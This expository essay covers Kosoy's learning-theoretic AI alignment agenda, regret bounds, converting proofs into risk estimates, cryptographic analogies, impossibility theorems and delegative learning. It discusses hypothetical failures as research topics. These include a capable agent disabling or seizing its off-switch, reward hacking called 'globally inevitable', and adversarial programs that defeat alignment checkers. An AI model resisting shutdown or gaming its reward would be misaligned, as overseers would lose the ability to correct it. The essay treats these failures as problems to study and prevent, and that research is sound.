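# Judging AI alignment proposals by their mathematical guarantees, and turning those guarantees into risk estimates

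## Where the idea of a mathematical risk assessment for AI comes from

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers or users intend. An alignment proposal describes a method for doing that, such as a training procedure or a design for a system that learns what its user wants by watching them. People in the field mostly argue about these proposals informally or run experiments on them. A smaller group of researchers wants to judge a proposal by what someone can prove about it, and hopes to eventually use such proofs to estimate how likely the method is to fail. That hope depends on how much anyone can learn about the risk of using a method from a proof about it.

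This version of the idea goes back to Vanessa Kosoy, who studied mathematics and worked for years as an algorithm engineer before turning to AI safety. In 2018 she described a research programme called the learning-theoretic agenda, named after learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when an algorithm can learn from data and how much data it needs. In her opening summary, she wrote that researchers should evaluate solutions by their formal mathematical properties, "ultimately aiming at a quantitative theory of risk assessment". She also wanted to settle which properties a good solution must have before looking for algorithms that have them.

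Kosoy argued that this much rigour was needed because humanity might get only one attempt at building a very powerful AI system, with little opportunity to correct assumptions by trial and error. She thought experiments on weaker systems would help less than people hoped, because without a theory nobody could tell which results would carry over to larger or different systems. She still expected some quantities in the risk analysis to depend on human beings and the physical world. She proposed to estimate these, with cautious margins for error, from physics, from the study of brains and the evolution of intelligence, and from experiments with weak AI. Even in the original plan, then, a risk figure would depend on both theorems and measurements, and the measurements could easily determine the result.

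### What the theorems are about

The proofs in Kosoy's programme concern agents. In an interview with Will Petillo, she described an agent as a system that has goals, learns a model of the world and uses that model to make long-term plans. This description covers humans as well as machines. The agent's environment is whatever it acts on and observes. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's next action after every possible history of observations. A hypothesis is a candidate description of the environment, precise enough to give probabilities for what the agent will observe after each action.

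For example, a delivery company might let a simple agent decide each morning whether a van takes the north road or the south road. Under hypothesis N, the north road is clear on 80% of mornings and the south road on 50%. Under hypothesis S, the figures are reversed. The agent's starting probabilities, called its prior, are one half for each hypothesis. It tries the north road on ten mornings and finds it clear on eight. That record is about 6.9 times as probable under N as under S, so Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, raises the probability of N to about 87%. The revised probabilities are the agent's posterior.

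Regret is the value an agent loses compared with the best policy for the environment it is in. If N is true, the best policy is to take the north road every day, which gives an expected 80 clear mornings in 100. An agent that spends ten of the 100 mornings learning about the south road can expect 77, so its regret is three clear mornings. This comparison is harsh because the best policy relies on knowledge the agent still has to acquire.

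A regret bound is a theorem that limits this loss, usually for every environment in some stated class. Suppose the bound for the van is three times the square root of the number of days. Over 100 days it allows a regret of 30 clear mornings, which is exactly what an agent would lose by taking the wrong road every day. Mathematicians call a true but useless bound like this vacuous. Over 10,000 days the same formula allows 300, or 0.03 of a clear morning per day, and over a million days it allows 0.003 per day. The average loss shrinks towards zero. This is called convergence, because the agent's performance approaches the best possible in its environment, whichever environment that is.

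Kosoy restated her programme in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), where she asks for guarantees that hold in each environment separately. An agent that does well on average over many imaginable universes might still do badly in the real one. Such guarantees are hard to get, partly because ordinary regret bounds fail in environments with traps, meaning irreversible bad outcomes.

Regret suits an agent that acts repeatedly. For a single estimate, the usual tool is an error bound, which limits the probability that the estimate is off by more than a given amount. Suppose the company wants to estimate the share of clear mornings on the north road to within five percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, 738 mornings of observation are enough, with a failure probability of at most 5%. This assumes that the mornings are independent and that the road is equally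 likely to be clear on each.

A regret bound is relevant to alignment because regret is a loss of value, as measured by some mathematical function. If that function captures what the user wants, an agent with low regret serves the user well, and the bound is to some extent a guarantee of alignment. Kosoy made this point in 2018 and added that the agent need not have direct access to the true function. It may have to learn what the user wants through some protocol, such as taking advice, and a theorem can still bound how much the user loses while it learns. No such theorem can establish that the function represents what the user really wants, so that has to be assumed.

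### The comparison with cryptography

In the 2023 restatement, Kosoy says explicitly that a proof of alignment would reduce the problem to becoming confident in the model's assumptions, but would not bring certainty. She considers this a much better position than relying on a chain of heuristic steps, any of which might be wrong or hide an unstated assumption. She compares it to computer security, where a provably secure protocol does not protect a user who chooses their birthday as a password. For AI, too, somebody would have to verify that the assumptions hold in the actual implementation, which might draw on physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology.

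Cryptographers seldom prove outright that a protocol is secure, and typically prove instead that anyone who broke it could also solve a mathematical problem that specialists believe is hard, such as factoring very large integers. For alignment, Kosoy similarly accepts assumptions that researchers cannot prove, but she wants considerable evidence for them, like the evidence for the best-known conjectures of computational complexity theory.

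Cryptographers have long used conditional proofs, with mixed results. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) review fifteen years of their own criticism of the field and call the meaning of "proof" in cryptography "conditional and contingent". They say a security proof needs a description of the protocol, a definition of the adversary, a set of assumptions and a formal argument. Any of these can fail. The description may omit a check whose absence an attacker can exploit. The definition may leave out things that real attackers do, such as timing how long a device takes to reject a message. The evidence for an assumption may be weak. The formal argument may contain a gap, or it may be correct but give a bound too loose to provide a useful guarantee for keys of practical size.

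The clearest case Koblitz and Menezes give is Bluetooth, the short-range wireless standard. When two devices pair, each sends the other a point on a mathematical curve, and both use these points to compute a shared secret key. Each device then displays a six-digit check number, and the owner confirms that the two numbers match. In 2009 the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this procedure was secure. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke it. A point on the curve has two coordinates, but real devices computed the check number from the first coordinate only. An attacker between the devices could therefore set the second coordinate to zero, and the check numbers would still match. In a quarter of cases both devices then ended up with a key of zero, which the attacker also knew. Koblitz and Menezes explain that Lindell's proof dealt with a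 different protocol from the one in the products. It treated each point as a single abstract object and computed the check number from the whole of it, so the owner would almost certainly have seen two different numbers during such an attack.

Researchers had proved that the handshake in WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks, keeps the encryption key it sets up secret and prevents forgery of the handshake messages. An attack made public in 2017 contradicted neither result. The attacker tricked a device into installing a key that was already in use, which reset the counters that keep encrypted packets distinct and made it possible to decrypt traffic. The formal models did not specify when a device should install the key. The theorems were correct and described the real handshake well enough, but the properties they established were too few to keep the traffic private.

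Koblitz and Menezes still value proofs because they force designers to be precise, and because a proof that rules out one category of attack lets testers concentrate on the others. But rechecking the algebra would not have exposed either weakness, because finding each one required comparing the mathematics with the device.

That comparison looks harder for alignment than for cryptography. Anyone can try to disprove the assumption that factoring is difficult, for decades if necessary, without endangering anybody. Several of the assumptions behind an alignment theorem concern people and what they want, and no similar test is available for those. Kosoy also lists the failure of realizability as an open problem. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. It will usually be false for a realistic agent, which has limited computing power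 and can consider only hypotheses much simpler than the world. The theory therefore needs a weaker assumption.

The agents in the theorems also differ from the systems that companies build. Those systems use deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, and Kosoy told Petillo that nobody has a good mathematical theory of why it works. She sees several ways to address this. Researchers might develop a theory of deep learning, or at least strong conjectures about it, and combine it with the theory of agents. They might design new algorithms that come with guarantees from the start. If neither works, they might reason by analogy from a simple algorithm with a proof to a practical one that resembles it. This analogy would give the weakest basis for a risk estimate, because the resemblance would itself be an assumption, and it is hard to see how anyone would put a probability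 on it.

Petillo asked her why researchers shouldn't just collect data on the systems people use and revise the theory whenever the data contradict it. Kosoy answered that a trend can hold until some threshold and then change completely, and that with dangerous systems the correction might come too late. This is a good argument for wanting a theory, but it doesn't show that the theory can be ready in time. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that the programme would lead to a solution but much less sure when, and most of the work was still ahead. The aim has stayed the same since then. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated request for funds for her research group, describes it as proving that alignment protocols work under clear, well-defined assumptions.

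### Two kinds of probability

The delivery company's 738 mornings illustrate a distinction that is central to this subject, between a probability *inside* a theorem and a probability *about* it. The 5% is inside the theorem. It is the chance that an unlucky run of mornings produces a misleading estimate, and it is correct provided that the mornings are independent and alike. But if the company collected its data in summer and the north road floods in winter, the mornings are not alike. The chance that the assumptions are false in this way is a probability about the theorem, and the proof cannot supply it. The company would have to look at weather records, and it might well conclude that this probability is far larger than 5%.

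Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, drew the same distinction for scientific estimates of catastrophic risk, with particle colliders as their test case. If experts calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, their figure is the probability of disaster given that their argument is sound. This is P(X | A), where X is the disaster and A is the soundness of the argument, but the person deciding about the experiment needs P(X). When the calculated figure is very small, P(X) can be much larger, because the chance of a hidden flaw in an argument is often much greater than one in a billion. Even a demonstration that the disaster is impossible, such as a proof of safety, only makes P(X | A) equal to zero, and P(X) can still be above zero because the demonstration may be mistaken.

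For AI, the conditional risk is the probability of failure if a guarantee's assumptions hold. The overall risk is the probability of failure after also accounting for doubt about those assumptions. Ord and colleagues divide that doubt into whether the background theory is adequate, whether the particular model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For an asteroid, the theory might be Newton's mechanics, the model might be a set of positions, velocities and masses, and the calculation might be the arithmetic that gives the chance of impact. The Bluetooth proof failed because its model was inadequate.

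People can also know one kind of probability much better than the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), probabilities seem to be clearly known only in textbook examples, such as dice that everyone takes to be fair. In practice, the failure rate of a component with a long, well-documented history is known far better than that of a new type of component, which an expert has to estimate. The probability inside a theorem is exact, like that of the dice, because it is stipulated in the model. The probability that the theorem's assumptions hold for a new AI system is much more like the expert's estimate.

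### From a theorem to a figure for risk

A failure probability is still only part of a risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five technical senses of "risk", and the one now standard in many disciplines is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of its severity. If severity means the number of people killed, the risk of an accident is the expected number of deaths. This usage entered risk analysis with an American study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, instead defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the Guide 51 definition for the most capable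 general-purpose AI systems.

Regret is an expected loss, so it already combines probability with severity, but it can hide the risk of a disaster. To take invented figures again, an agent that always loses one unit of value has the same regret as an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a thousand units. If losing a thousand units is a disaster, hardly anyone would consider the two agents equally safe.

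Getting from a theorem to a risk estimate therefore takes several steps:

1. Choose a property of the system's behaviour whose violation would bring about the harm in question.
2. Prove that, under listed assumptions, the system violates this property at most so often, or by at most so much.
3. Work out the bound for the actual system, with its real amount of data and period of use, and discard it if it is vacuous.
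4. Check every assumption against the system as built and the conditions in which people will use it.
5. Estimate how likely the assumptions are to hold and how likely failure is if they do not, and combine these estimates with the bound into an overall risk.
6. Add evidence from tests, above all on failures that the theorem does not cover.
7. Estimate how much harm each kind of failure would do in the world, and compare the result with the level of risk that society will accept.

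A limited search found no published work that carries out all seven steps for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a 2025 statement of research goals, treats quantitative bounds as a possible route to the kind of assurance industry already expects for jet engines and nuclear reactors. According to the same statement, current methods cannot yet give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. As late as April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues described the use of established risk management techniques in frontier AI as comparatively limited.

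## Choosing the property a proposal must satisfy

Anyone who wants a risk estimate from a theorem must first decide what the theorem should establish. Two theorems about the same system can differ greatly in how much they help estimate risk, even if both are true and sound reassuring.

### The forms a guarantee can take

The delivery van illustrates the main forms, again with invented figures. The agent starts with even odds on two hypotheses, N and S. Under N, the north road is clear on 80% of mornings and the south road on 50%. Under S, these figures are reversed. Each morning the agent takes the road more likely to be clear according to its posterior. Each wrong choice reduces the expected number of clear mornings by 0.3.

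A short calculation gives several guarantees at once. Let R be the probability of the agent's record so far under the false hypothesis, divided by its probability under the true one. The agent can take the wrong road only when R is at least 1. Whichever road it takes, each morning multiplies the expected value of √R by √(0.8 × 0.5) + √(0.2 × 0.5), which is √0.9. After t mornings the expected value of √R is therefore 0.9^(t/2), and the probability that R is at least 1 is no greater than that.

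The chance of a wrong choice therefore tends to zero, which is convergence in the limit. Convergence alone doesn't limit that chance on any particular morning, since an agent that took the south road for a million mornings and only then began to learn would also converge. The formula is a finite-time bound, and it shows that the chance of a wrong choice is at most 4.3% after 60 mornings and about 0.5% after 100.

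Other guarantees limit the total loss except in a small fraction δ of cases. The chance that the agent *ever* takes the wrong road after its first t mornings is also at most 0.9^(t/2), by a standard inequality. So with a probability of at least 95%, the agent makes no mistakes after the first 57 mornings and loses at most about 17 clear mornings in total. In the other 5% of cases, the guarantee does not limit the loss.

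Adding up the chances of error over all mornings gives an expected loss of at most 5.9 clear mornings, however long the van runs. This bound covers the worst case within the stated class, so it holds whether N or S is true. If a competitor starts blocking whichever road the van usually takes, neither hypothesis is true and the bound no longer applies.

A bound on the average loss over a prior is a weaker guarantee. If the agent starts out 99% sure of N, its expected loss averaged over that prior is at most 0.8 of a clear morning, which looks like an improvement. But if S is true, the same calculation guarantees only that the loss is below about 19 clear mornings. The average looks good because S has very little weight in the prior.

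| Form of guarantee | What it establishes for the van | What it contributes to a risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence in the limit | The chance of a wrong choice tends to zero | No figure for any finite period |
| Finite-time bound | At most a 4.3% chance of a wrong choice after 60 mornings | A figure for a stated date or period |
| Bound with probability 1 − δ | A loss of at most 17, with 95% probability | A limit, and a ceiling on the chance of exceeding it |
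| Worst-case bound | An expected loss of at most 5.9 under N or S | A figure that needs no probabilities for N and S |
| Average over a prior | An expected loss of at most 0.8, but perhaps 19 under S | A figure only as good as the prior |

The form of a guarantee matters even when the mathematics behind it is the same. Suppose the company would go bankrupt if it lost 30 clear mornings. The bound on expected loss alone shows only that the chance of bankruptcy is at most 5.9/30, or about 20%. But losing 30 clear mornings takes 100 wrong choices, so at least one of them must come after the first 99 mornings, and the chance of that is below 0.6%, a much more useful figure for a risk analyst.

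Judging alignment proposals by average performance is especially risky. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that mainstream AI research improves average performance, whereas alignment research has to limit the worst outcomes, including those that hostile users provoke. If a system scores 99.9% on a benchmark, the 0.1% of cases it failed are therefore more informative than the score.

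A single theorem can combine several of these forms. In control theory, *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) gives such a theorem for a controller that must stay safe while learning an unknown quantity. Over a horizon of T steps, the permitted failure probability is 1/T², or one in a million for a thousand steps, and the worst-case regret grows roughly as the square root of T log T. The regret bound contains an unspecified constant, so it gives no figure until someone works out that constant. The result also depends on a condition that the paper calls "alignment", meaning that the manoeuvre that keeps the system safe also supplies the information it needs to learn. This sense of the word is unrelated to human intentions.

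### Property first or algorithm first

Kosoy wants to choose the property before anyone looks for the algorithm. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes contrasts this with the more common approach, which he follows. Researchers start with an algorithm that might grow into a very capable AI, such as a deep neural network or, in his case, the learning algorithms of the human brain. They then ask what would go wrong with it and try to fix that. The post includes Kosoy's replies.

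Byrnes uses Kosoy's Hippocratic principle as an example of a property. Under this principle, an AI should not make things worse than they would be if the user carried on alone, judged by the user's own beliefs. In one scheme for satisfying it, the AI and the user share a keyboard, and at each step the AI either acts or lets the user act. The user regularly reports how likely she thinks she is to succeed or fail over the next hour, day or month without further help. The AI learns from this what she tends to do and how it turns out.

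Suppose a person correctly gives herself at most a 1% chance of disaster in the next hour. An AI draws five plans at random from its model of what she might do and follows the one that looks best. Even if it always mistakes a disastrous plan for the best one, the chance of disaster is at most 5%. There would be no such limit if the AI searched every possible plan for the highest score. The AI takes over for the hour only if it can show that this will raise her chance of eventual success. Byrnes's figures assume that the AI's model of her is accurate, but the proof needs only a limit on how inaccurate the model is.

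Kosoy argues for theory partly because she doubts that experimental results carry over to larger or different systems. An example in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* illustrates the difficulty, although she uses it to show that a certain kind of regret bound is impossible. An agent types a password in binary digits and learns only at the end whether the whole string was right. It needs about eight tries on average for a four-digit password and about 550 billion for a 40-digit one, which would take more than 17,000 years at one try per second. Testers who had seen only the short version, and didn't know why it was easy, might expect the long one to take ten times as long.

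Kosoy thinks theory and experiment together can support extrapolation even when the theory cannot produce numbers by itself. A model that did well in training can still act unsafely later for many reasons. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, mentions changed inputs, worst-case prompts from an attacker, a misspecified reward and failures of human oversight. None of this favours Kosoy's order of work over Byrnes's, because Byrnes wants theorems too.

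Byrnes and Kosoy disagree about what the proofs would have to contain. As Byrnes reconstructs Kosoy's approach, a proof that an AI won't seize control of its own off-switch need not mention off-switches. Seizing the switch would score badly on the objective, and a regret bound shows that the AI scores well, so the AI leaves the switch alone. Byrnes finds this suspiciously easy, because whenever he thinks about an actual algorithm that could become very capable, making it provably willing to be switched off looks very hard. Kosoy answered that a theorem in cryptography covers every attack allowed by its model without listing them, and that reaching such a theorem takes a lot of work. She added that she does use unusual failure modes to check whether she has assumed a problem away in her models.

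Byrnes had a reason to think the failure modes would come back. Suppose learners of some type lose track of their goals when their concepts change, and so perform badly, unless their designers add a special feature to prevent it. Then a regret bound can hold only for learners of that type that have the feature, and its proof has to explain why the feature works. Byrnes expects human-level AI to be of this type. Inventing new concepts, he argues, requires a learner that sets itself subgoals, makes plans and monitors its own thinking, and such a learner may well find it useful to disable its off-switch. Kosoy agreed that a capable learner has to direct its own thinking and said she was trying to formalise this. But she denied assuming some simpler class of algorithms. Her work was about a class of properties, and she left open which algorithms would have them.

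Byrnes's more basic worry was that algorithms with strong guarantees may not exist at human-level capability. In a related discussion, Kosoy called this their major disagreement. She sees human brains and deep learning as evidence that such algorithms exist. No algorithm can learn everything, so each must be good at learning some range of hypotheses. Because brains and neural networks are so general, she expects their range to have a simple mathematical description and corresponding performance bounds. Byrnes objected that nobody has a performance guarantee for the brain or for AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go, and Kosoy replied that research is about getting things one doesn't yet have.

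He then predicted that any such proof would include a lemma that the learner is aligned, which would make the regret bound irrelevant. She could not see what that lemma could be other than a performance guarantee.

The brain is strong evidence that powerful learning algorithms exist, but weaker evidence that anyone can prove useful bounds about them, because evolution does not select for algorithms that are easy to analyse. The problems for which researchers have bounds are much simpler than those the brain solves. Kosoy's master's thesis analyses regret in a form of linear bandit, a repeated choice among options in which no choice affects what is available later, using hypotheses that can describe part of the world and make no prediction about the rest. If researchers obtain bounds for much more capable learners and the failure modes never appear in the proofs, that will count against Byrnes.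 Until then, there may be no known algorithm that satisfies a well-chosen property, and so no system whose risk anyone could estimate.

### What impossibility theorems rule out

A theorem can also count against a proposal by showing that no method can have the property the proposal is meant to have. Impossibility results depend on assumptions as much as positive results do, so a designer needs to know which assumption to give up.

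A common argument of this kind relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about the behaviour of computer programs. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) use it to show that no checker can decide, for every AI model, whether all the model's outputs are acceptable. This holds even if a "judge function" already settles whether any single output is acceptable.

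Their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explains why. Suppose a checker is always right. An adversary can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. The program then produces an unacceptable output if the checker approves it and behaves well if the checker rejects it, so the checker is wrong either way.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) restates the argument and limits it to properties of what a program does. This excludes properties of the program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, which is easy to decide. The paper's corollary refers to "a Turing-complete AGI", a system that can carry out any computation given enough memory. The singular wording could mislead, because Rice's theorem concerns a single procedure that must work for every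 program. The theorem does not rule out proving that one particular program is safe, or building a checker that sometimes answers "don't know".

A designer can therefore restrict the class of programs. Melo and colleagues suggest starting from components with proved properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. A standard neural network performs a fixed amount of computation, so it always stops. If its inputs are L bits long, somebody could in principle check all 2^L of them, but for 100-bit inputs this would take about 40 trillion years at a billion checks per second. A faster method is to run the judge function on every output and replace any output it rejects with an approved default. That guarantee fails if the model runs in a loop, as AI agents do, because the loop might never produce an output to check. A limit on the number of steps restores it. The filter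 is still only as reliable as the judge function, which the theorem takes as given even though writing it is part of the alignment problem.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) instead studies how much communication agreement requires. A group of N participants, human and artificial, exchange messages about M objectives. They agree when, with probability above 1 − δ, their estimates of every objective's expected value differ by at most ε. Nayebi proves that in some cases any method of communication needs a number of bits at least proportional to M × N² × log(1/ε), so doubling the participants quadruples this minimum. The theorem assumes that participants are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and communicate without noise, and Nayebi argues that real participants can only do worse.

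The theorem shows that some combinations of objectives and starting beliefs require this much communication, but others may need less. The minimum is also tiny for a short list of objectives. With five objectives, ten participants and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 3,300 bits, or some 400 bytes, ignoring a constant factor. The minimum becomes impractically large only if the number of objectives is enormous, for example if almost every situation needs its own. For one broad class of protocols, Nayebi proves a stronger lower bound, which also rises with the number of possible situations. Participants could also agree closely about a badly chosen objective, so agreement alone does not ensure safety.

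Nayebi also shows that when participants have limited computing power and learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of possible situations. Many samples are needed because rare situations are easy to miss. If a hazard occurs in one situation in a million, 10,000 random samples have a 99% chance of missing it. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, is "globally inevitable". This conclusion goes beyond the sampling theorem, because a system must also reach the unsampled situations and exploit them. It is still sound advice to agree on a few objectives, use whatever structure the task has, and concentrate testing on the situations where failure would be most dangerous.

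Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, draws a much broader conclusion. It is a position paper that proves no theorems of its own, and several of the theorems it relies on concern the difficulty of verification. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For systems that can carry out any computation, checking is undecidable in general. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. "Not solvable" therefore means that no general guarantee is available for open-ended use.

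That is a reasonable reading of the theorems, but it isn't an objection to a proposal that limits the system or its use. The main alternative Großmann considers is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes combining a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. Großmann objects that the resulting guarantee depends on the specification and the world model, and that having an accurate model of an open environment is a strong assumption.

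The claim that alignment is not *sufficient* matters more for the choice of property. A model that fails once in a million uses will fail about once a day if people use it a million times a day. Systems that each behave acceptably can also produce harmful results when they interact, although Großmann admits that none of the experiments cited as evidence showed that the individual systems were perfectly aligned beforehand. A designer can respond by proving a property of the whole deployment, including the number of uses and the other systems involved, but this theorem is harder to prove.

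### Criteria for a useful property

A useful property should imply safety in terms an outsider accepts. "Low regret" doesn't pass this test until somebody explains what the agent loses and why losing little of it keeps people safe. The Hippocratic principle does better, because most people understand "no worse than the user would have done alone". An outsider might still ask about harm to other people, or about users who are wrong about what is good for them. Fixing the property in advance also helps. Großmann warns that if people work out what was intended only after seeing the outcome, they can describe almost any harm as misalignment, and nobody can test the claim.

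To support a risk estimate, the guarantee should also bound the chance of disaster over the whole period in which people will use the system. The 5% limit in the Hippocratic example applies to only one hour. If the chance were as high as 5% in each of 20 independent hours, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 64%.

Finally, somebody must be able to check the assumptions. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) offers a useful format for certifying systems in which AI agents work through several stages. Each certificate gives a lower confidence bound on reliability, the assumptions behind the bound, and the tasks, model versions and arrangement of stages for which it holds. Upgrading a model invalidates the certificate because it covers only the listed versions.

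The delivery company can check its assumptions by counting clear mornings. The Hippocratic scheme assumes that the user judges her own chance of disaster accurately. Researchers could test this for everyday failures by comparing her forecasts with what happened, but they can't do this for a kind of disaster that has never occurred.

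## Reading a regret bound when mistakes cannot be undone

Most theorems about learning rely on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes, because it usually learns what an action does by trying it. For example, a delivery driver who takes the wrong road on Monday can take the right one on Tuesday. When a single action can do permanent damage, regret bounds are harder to prove and easier to misread.

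### What the bound promises

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines regret for an agent that plans far ahead. In every round the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on that state. Later rewards count for less. The reward in round n has weight (1 − γ)γⁿ, where γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. These weights add up to 1, so the agent's total, its utility, also lies between 0 and 1. The agent in effect plans about 1/(1 − γ) rounds ahead, or 1,000 rounds if γ is 0.999. Its regret is

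regret = (highest expected utility any policy can reach in this environment) − (expected utility of the agent's policy).

Ideally a bound on this regret falls to zero as γ approaches 1, so an agent with a long enough horizon loses almost nothing.

The probability of disaster that such a bound allows depends on when the disaster happens. Suppose the reward is 1 in every round until a disaster and 0 from then on, and the bound on regret is 0.01. A disaster in the first round would remove all the utility, so its chance is at most 1%. With γ at 0.999, a disaster after 2,300 rounds would remove only the last tenth of the utility, so the same bound allows its chance to be as high as 10%. People who would suffer from the late disaster have no reason to discount it this way.

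For the bound to guarantee alignment, the reward must also represent what people want, but the learner need not see that reward, as Kosoy noted in 2018. In one recent theorem, by Benjamin Plaut and colleagues at Berkeley, the agent never observes rewards and learns only by watching what a human does when it asks for help. Its behaviour can't depend on a reward it never sees, so the same bound holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, including one that nobody has managed to write down. But the theorem compares the agent with the human, not with the best possible policy. Where a system does learn a reward from data, somebody has to check how well that reward matches what people want.

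### Two buttons

Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons. In world 1, button A gives a reward of 0 forever, and button B gives a reward of 1 forever. In world 2, the buttons are swapped. The agent cannot find out which world it is in before it presses a button.

If the agent presses A with probability p, its expected utility in world 1 is 1 − p. The best policy there gets 1, so the agent's regret is p. In world 2 its regret is 1 − p. The two regrets add up to 1, so the larger is at least 1/2. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the agent can't use anything it learns after pressing a button. Therefore no learner has a vanishing regret bound over both worlds, or over any larger class that contains them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

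Kosoy has pointed out that the example formally has no trap if a fair coin inside the environment decides which button is the good one. There is then only one possible world, and even the best policy for it ends in permanent loss half the time. Every choice therefore has zero regret, although the agent is just as likely to end up in the bad state as before. To turn a regret bound into a risk figure, an analyst also needs to know how often the best policy ends in disaster.

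Most published regret bounds rely on assumptions that avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. According to Kosoy, researchers either assume that the environment has no traps or divide time into episodes. In some versions the environment resets after each episode. In others it doesn't, and the bound covers regret within each episode, taking all earlier mistakes as given. If an agent makes a mistake in the first episode that leaves its later actions with no effect, it has zero regret in every later episode because no other action would do better. Algorithms designed for such bounds explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter. In an invented example, an agent that tries a random action once in 100 rounds, where one action in ten is a trap, has about a 0.005% chance of still being safe after 10,000 rounds.

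An agent that does better must get its knowledge of traps from somewhere other than trial and error. Children get it from their parents, but Kosoy noted that this doesn't explain how humanity as a whole got it, since humanity had nobody to ask. She speculated that people may live in a fairly forgiving environment, where a small group can seldom ruin everything. A critic answered that people have avoided nuclear war by thinking about it, and that trial and error would not have been enough. They agreed that the theory needs some assumption about the environment, but they did not agree on which one.

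### Delegating to an advisor

Delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy's proposal of 2019, takes the missing knowledge from a human advisor. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each describes how the environment responds to actions and also how the advisor behaves. The reward is a known function of the state. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The agent gives every hypothesis the same probability and divides time into intervals of equal length.
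2. At the start of an interval it draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and adopts a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
3. Before each action it checks every hypothesis it still holds. If the advisor would sometimes take this action under all of them, the agent takes it.
4. If the advisor would never take the action under even one of them, the agent delegates. The advisor acts, and the agent sees both the advisor's action and the resulting state.
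5. The agent updates its beliefs after every round and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. If it drops the one it was following, it takes only actions that pass the check until the interval ends, and delegates when there are none.

In the two-button example, the agent might draw world 1 and plan to press B. In world 2 the advisor would never press B, so the agent delegates to the advisor. The advisor presses B, and the agent rules out world 2, having asked for help once and lost nothing.

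Without the check in the third step, as the critic of Kosoy's programme pointed out, an agent that gave a 5% probability to a world where nuclear war does good would start a war with 5% probability in each interval. The check makes the agent hand over to the advisor instead, because under its other hypotheses the advisor would never start a war.

The proof requires that the advisor never take an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state it have more than some minimum probability, ε, of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. Kosoy calls such an advisor "ε-sane". The first condition means that any action the advisor might take is safe, so the agent can enter a trap only after wrongly dropping the true hypothesis. The second means that the best action is always among those the advisor might take. Even if the advisor takes it only one time in ten, the agent can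 learn to take it nearly every time and so outperform the advisor, which it could not do by always delegating.

Under these conditions, regret is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4), so halving the bound requires a horizon 16 times as long. The number of delegations grows roughly as the fourth root of the horizon. The constant depends on the number of hypotheses and actions, on ε and on the loss from recoverable mistakes, and it includes a factor not specified in the theorem.

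The constant can be large. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1, and both the measure of recoverable mistakes and the unspecified factor set to 1, the bound is about 86 × (1 − γ)^(1/4). Regret can never exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous until the horizon reaches about 55 million rounds, or 21 months at one action per second. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take a horizon of about 175 million years at the same rate. The bound on the average over the ten hypotheses is ten times smaller and stops being vacuous at about 5,500 rounds, but it allows the agent to do much worse under one of them. The algorithm may perform far better than either bound, but a risk estimate based on the theorem cannot assume that it does.

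### Whether the advisor stays sane

The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor questioned whether anyone could be such an advisor. She argued that to avoid catastrophic actions, the advisor would need to understand a good deal about how the AI makes decisions, including its model of the world.

Kosoy accepted part of this. A person may act sensibly when working alone but not when sharing control, because their next action depends on unspoken reasoning as well as on past events. If the AI acts for an hour exactly as the advisor would have, the advisor still hasn't done the reasoning behind those actions and may be unable to continue. She proposed that the advisor keep a diary, writing down as much of their reasoning as possible. The AI learns to behave like the advisor at their best, so it keeps the diary too, and whoever takes over can read it.

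Taylor replied that the AI also changes the world the advisor has to act in. For example, it might be halfway through building a nuclear reactor when it delegates to an advisor who doesn't understand reactors. The AI could first explain the reactor in the diary, but she thought this amounted to requiring that the AI be transparent, which is itself a hard problem. Kosoy answered that designers would not need a separate technique for transparency, because an advisor would not build a reactor without reading an explanation of it, so an AI limited to what the advisor might do would not either.

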